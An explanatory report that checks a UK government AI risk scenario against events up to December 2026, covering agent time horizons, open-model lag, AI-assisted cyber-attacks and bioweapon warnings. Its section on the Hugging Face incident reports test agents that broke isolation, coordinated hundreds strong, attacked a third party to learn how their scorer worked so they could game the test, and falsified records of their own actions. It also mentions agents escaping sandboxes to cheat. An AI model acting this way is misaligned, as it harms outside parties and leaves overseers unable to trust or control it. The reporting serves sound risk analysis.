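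The new scenarios omit the sudden jump that surprised even the big laboratories. In Open Frontier, open systems catch up after progress at the frontier slows, which should give authorities more warning. None of the new scenarios covers what would happen if anyone could download a system that outperforms experts at almost everything.

Transformation Economy comes closer to that than its access score of 1 suggests. Its leading systems match an average person at most cognitive tasks from 2029, and open-weight systems are about 18 months behind. If that gap holds, systems that anyone can download would reach the same level between mid-2030 and mid-2031, as the scenario ends or soon after. GO-Science did note that open-weight systems in this future give serious help to malicious users.

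### Room for a better future

"Augmented Growth" replaced "Unpredictable Advanced AI" in the set. In this new scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and the economy booms. Dangerous incidents have led developers to make AI much safer, and allied countries have agreed on standards. GO-Science added the scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

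This is a better reason for the change than the overlap with "Knife Edge". The workshop participants had found risks much easier to imagine than benefits, and GO-Science had acknowledged that its choice of scenarios probably contributed to this. Officials also need to know whether a policy would be a hindrance if AI turned out fairly well.

But Augmented Growth seems to conflict with the rule that no scenario may include new UK policy. Its shared safety standards come from allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, and the UK probably could not help set international standards without having a policy on them. In 2023 most of the experts thought that a good outcome would need government action, and the new scenario seems to depend on it.

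GO-Science could have defended the decision better by pointing to Open Frontier, which already covers most of the danger from open models and explains more believably how they catch up. By dropping the scenario, GO-Science gave up the most extreme test of a government's ability to respond. Departments can still write that test themselves, since GO-Science encourages them to develop more specific stories from the set and provides a summary of its capability forecasts to help.

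Three weeks after the revision, Global Government Forum published *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), an article for civil servants. It described the five new scenarios and the exercises that go with them, but did not mention that one of the old scenarios had been dropped.

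## How the scenario's claims compare with events up to December 2026

GO-Science presented "Unpredictable Advanced AI" as a scenario rather than a forecast, so a mismatch with events is not an error. The story also runs to 2030, and its breakthrough comes only in the late 2020s. Readers can still check which of its mechanisms have appeared so far, and where and when.

### Capable agents came early

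The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. In its 2026 revision, GO-Science gave the horizon of the leading models on software tasks as about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had added harder tasks by then, so the 12-hour and 27-hour figures are not directly comparable.

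METR tests models on tasks that people have also attempted, and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took. It assumes that each doubling in that time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Outside that range, METR's assumption held fairly well. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looked, but does not affect the recent growth, which matters more here.

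The exact horizons are also uncertain. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how uncertainty about human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

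The 27-hour figure also covers only tasks with checkable answers. Models did much worse when METR tried some tasks that depend on judgement. They designed evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ordinary work may be harder still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI had found in its own work and 41 times what Google had. This is a good reason to distrust the extrapolations, though it doesn't contradict METR's direct measurements.

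Even on a cautious reading, agents that could plan and carry out hours of skilled work existed by 2026, somewhat earlier than in GO-Science's scenario. The big laboratories built the leading models themselves, and the length of the tasks these models could complete grew through repeated doublings, whereas in the scenario a sudden jump takes those laboratories by surprise.

### Open models are a few months behind

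In June 2026 GO-Science cited a lag of roughly three months between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. At the end of the year the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Even so, open models have stayed closer to the frontier than most of GO-Science's experts seemed to expect in 2023.

METR's doubling time gives a rough idea of what such a lag means. If the leading models have a horizon of 27 hours, models three months behind would have one of about 15 hours. With the 18-month lag in "Transformation Economy", one of the 2026 scenarios, the horizon would be under an hour. The calculation assumes that a lag on general benchmarks also applies to long tasks, which may not be true. Still, it suggests that an attacker using an open model loses some ability but is far from harmless.

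In the scenario, the open-source developers are first, and the laboratories need a few weeks to catch up. So far, open models have trailed closed ones, which gives governments and companies some months to see a dangerous ability in a closed model and prepare before anyone can download an open model that has it. They may have longer than the published lag, because laboratories also use unreleased models internally.

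### Cheaper training without the shortage

In the scenario, a conflict cuts off a key chip manufacturer in 2025. No such conflict happened, and the big companies did not run short of resources in the way the scenario requires. GO-Science noted that capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025 as they built more AI infrastructure.

The closest match to this part of the story is the cheaply trained model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It supports GO-Science's idea that developers with fewer resources can get near the frontier by finding cheaper methods. Scarcity may have been part of the reason for DeepSeek's cheaper methods, because US export controls had restricted Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips since 2022. But one government imposed that shortage on another country's companies, whereas the scenario's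 shortage is global. DeepSeek is also a company backed by a hedge fund, which makes it very different from the story's community of independent developers.

The experts GO-Science consulted in 2023 reasoned that open-source developers would catch up when the leaders slowed down. The leaders did not slow down, but open models stayed close anyway. Cheaper methods did not put open models ahead, perhaps partly because DeepSeek published its methods, so companies with many more chips could use them too.

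### Tools built for defenders

In the scenario, open-source developers make autonomous agents by combining several narrower systems. The nearest real equivalents to have caused documented harm are "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model use hacking tools and work through an attack step by step. Developers originally designed them for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to find weak points.

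The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) named six of these frameworks in November 2026 and identified one, Artex, as the most prominent. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Artex was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

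This is a good match for the part of the scenario in which people quickly use freely available agents to cause harm, but a poor match for the breakthrough. The NCSC said the tools these agents use "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. The frameworks mainly save attackers time and money.

The frameworks do not depend on open models either. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the frameworks' wide availability, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the interface through which customers use a company's closed model, and the resellers sell access to it without permission. GO-Science's scenario does not include this route, and the danger in it comes from open release. A company can still close its API, but it will find it harder to identify who is misusing its model if the attacker buys access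 through a reseller.

### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

The broadest official evidence on misuse comes from the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post of 24 November. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyber-attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. AI agents were faster and searched more exhaustively than people working without such tools, learned immediately from their failures, and cost little to run at scale.

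The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited, and said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The current frameworks are also "noisy" and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future ones might be stealthier. Martin's report contains no figures for the size of the rise.

Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. AI was helping people find software flaws very quickly, and the developers of the Linux kernel alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible, because attackers can use AI to exploit old and neglected weaknesses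 without exploiting newly discovered ones. But the evidence of a rise is recent and covers only a few months.

According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile groups but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. So far, misuse of AI looks more like the high-volume crime in "AI 'Wild West'" than the sudden, severe damage in "Unpredictable Advanced AI".

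This could change. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet reliable enough. On 1 December the NCSC warned in a more urgent post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

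### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

The clearest case of agents doing damage while pursuing a set goal began in July 2026 at OpenAI, a closed laboratory. OpenAI was testing several models, including one for internal use only, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

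OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They divided up the work, and one agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which started on 11 July and wound down the next day after many of the agents' runs had ended.

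Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway. The Decoder, a technology news site, had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

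The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway. They also extensively researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale.

The researchers spent only six days investigating at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the enormous volume of text. They also lacked data on a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, but the researchers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cases they noted.

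METR said Anthropic had reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped from sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) to cheat on tasks. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

These events closely match the scenario's account of side effects, in which agents take over other people's data and computers to finish a task. But GO-Science expected this danger to come from members of the public using open-source agents, and did not foresee that closed models would do this while their own developers were testing them. The OpenAI agents also tampered with records and organised themselves in hundreds, which the scenario's agents never do. Such tampering makes a system harder to oversee, so the incident came closer to loss of control than anything in the scenario.

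Open models may well behave in the same way without anyone finding out. OpenAI could hand over more than a thousand transcripts because the agents ran on its own systems, but no company has such a record when people run open models on private computers. The lack of well-documented accidents with open agents is therefore weak evidence that they are safer.

### Bioweapons

The bioweapon plots are the hardest part of the scenario to check, because a government that discovered one might keep it secret. In 2026 GO-Science warned that AI's "dual-use scientific capabilities", which can serve both research and weapons, could cause significant harm even if the technology did not improve dramatically. It also wrote that AI systems had crossed critical thresholds in 2025 and, citing an Anthropic announcement, that these systems "substantially increase the risk of severe misuse".

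That is an official judgement that the danger has grown since 2023. It concerns what AI could do for an attacker and is not evidence that any terrorist group is using agents to develop a biological weapon.

### Discoveries by closed models

In the scenario, academics use open-source agents to develop vaccines and materials for storing energy. AI has contributed to major discoveries, though not quite these. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses the company's closed Gemini models to write and improve algorithms. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

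Open-source software has benefited from closed models too. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding security flaws, had discovered an exploitable memory bug in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. SQLite's developers fixed the bug before it reached an official release.

Both achievements are in fields where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reported that training has brought the largest gains in such fields. A vaccine needs laboratory work and clinical trials, so the kind of progress in the story will probably take longer to confirm.

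### The claims side by side

| Claim in the scenario | Result by December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable agents arrive in the late 2020s | Seen, and early | Public models complete some software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more |
| Open models reach the frontier | Partly seen | The best are some months behind closed models |
| Open-source developers build powerful agents by combining tools | Partly seen | Attackers use widely available frameworks, but these were not a breakthrough |
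| A conflict in 2025 causes a global chip shortage | Contrary to events | Large companies greatly increased their spending on AI infrastructure |
| Developers with fewer resources find cheaper methods | Partly seen | DeepSeek did, but it is a company and did not overtake the leaders |
| Agents cause damage while pursuing a set goal | Seen | OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face during a test |
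| Misuse grows faster than authorities can respond | Partly seen | AI-assisted attacks have risen, but good security practice would stop nearly all of them |
| Terrorist groups use agents to develop bioweapons | Not seen | Official warnings concern the risk, not known plots |
| Open-source agents speed up science | Partly seen | AI has helped make discoveries, but closed models produced the cases above |
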